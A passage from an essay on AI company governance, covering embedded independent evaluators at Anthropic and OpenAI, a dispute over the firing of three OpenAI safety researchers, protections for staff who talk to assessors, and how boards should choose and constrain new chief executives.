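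Companies have also started letting evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

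Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, which makes those assessors less independent than bank examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss. An assessor who expects to need another invitation has a reason to soften a report, even if nobody asks for it. Giving OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, rather than the chief executive, the power to end an assessor's access would reduce that pressure.

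Embedded assessors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that he considered this communication part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

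Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason for the dismissals, since a company needs to protect security details that would help an attacker. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up whichever side is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Coast Guard concluded that staff at OceanGate had learned from firings that they could lose their jobs for raising safety concerns.

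Companies could avoid most such disputes by agreeing in advance what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission. Employees who kept to that list would be safe, and a company that fired one anyway would have to explain why to the assessor. The safety committee, not management, should review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect.

### Choosing the next leader

Boards have more influence choosing a chief executive than trying to remove one. The evidence on succession showed that they tend to replace a retiring chief executive with someone equally confident, so an amicable handover deserves at least as much care as a crisis.

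A board choosing a new leader should look at how candidates have treated people who disagreed with them. It could ask each candidate about the last time someone persuaded them to stop a project they believed in, and then talk to that person. It should also interview people who left the candidate's team. All three of OceanGate's directors of engineering told investigators that Rush made the engineering decisions himself, and any board member who had asked them would have learned this. The private forecasts described earlier would also show which internal candidates recognize the limits of their knowledge.

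A reckless executive can succeed by luck, so a board should also ask what would have happened if the candidate's biggest bet had failed, and who would have suffered the consequences. But it shouldn't simply pick the most cautious person available. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board fires chief executives who are too timid as well as those who are too sure. An AI company that falls far behind also loses much of its influence over the others.

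The terms of the job matter as much as the person. Before being appointed, a new chief executive could agree that the board appoints and dismisses the head of safety, and that the head of safety can delay a release until the board has met. These terms are much harder to impose on a founder who has run the company for ten years. The board should also keep an emergency successor ready, ideally someone staff already trust. OpenAI's board went through two interim chief executives in five days, which made Altman's return look like the only way to keep the company together.

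A founder who steps down may still hold a lot of power. Page and Brin kept their votes at Google. Anthropic's founders can keep their special share whoever runs the company, so a hired successor who wanted to slow down would need their support, or at least the trust's. The founders' remaining power could protect a careful successor from impatient investors, or stop a successor from undoing a founder's mistake.

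Zuckerberg and Musk will in effect choose their own successors at Meta and SpaceX, and no director can prevent it. Only a law could give anyone else a say. British banks already need financial regulators' approval before a new chief executive or chief risk officer starts work. A regulator of frontier AI developers could have the same power, and could use it to refuse a candidate who had punished staff for reporting problems.
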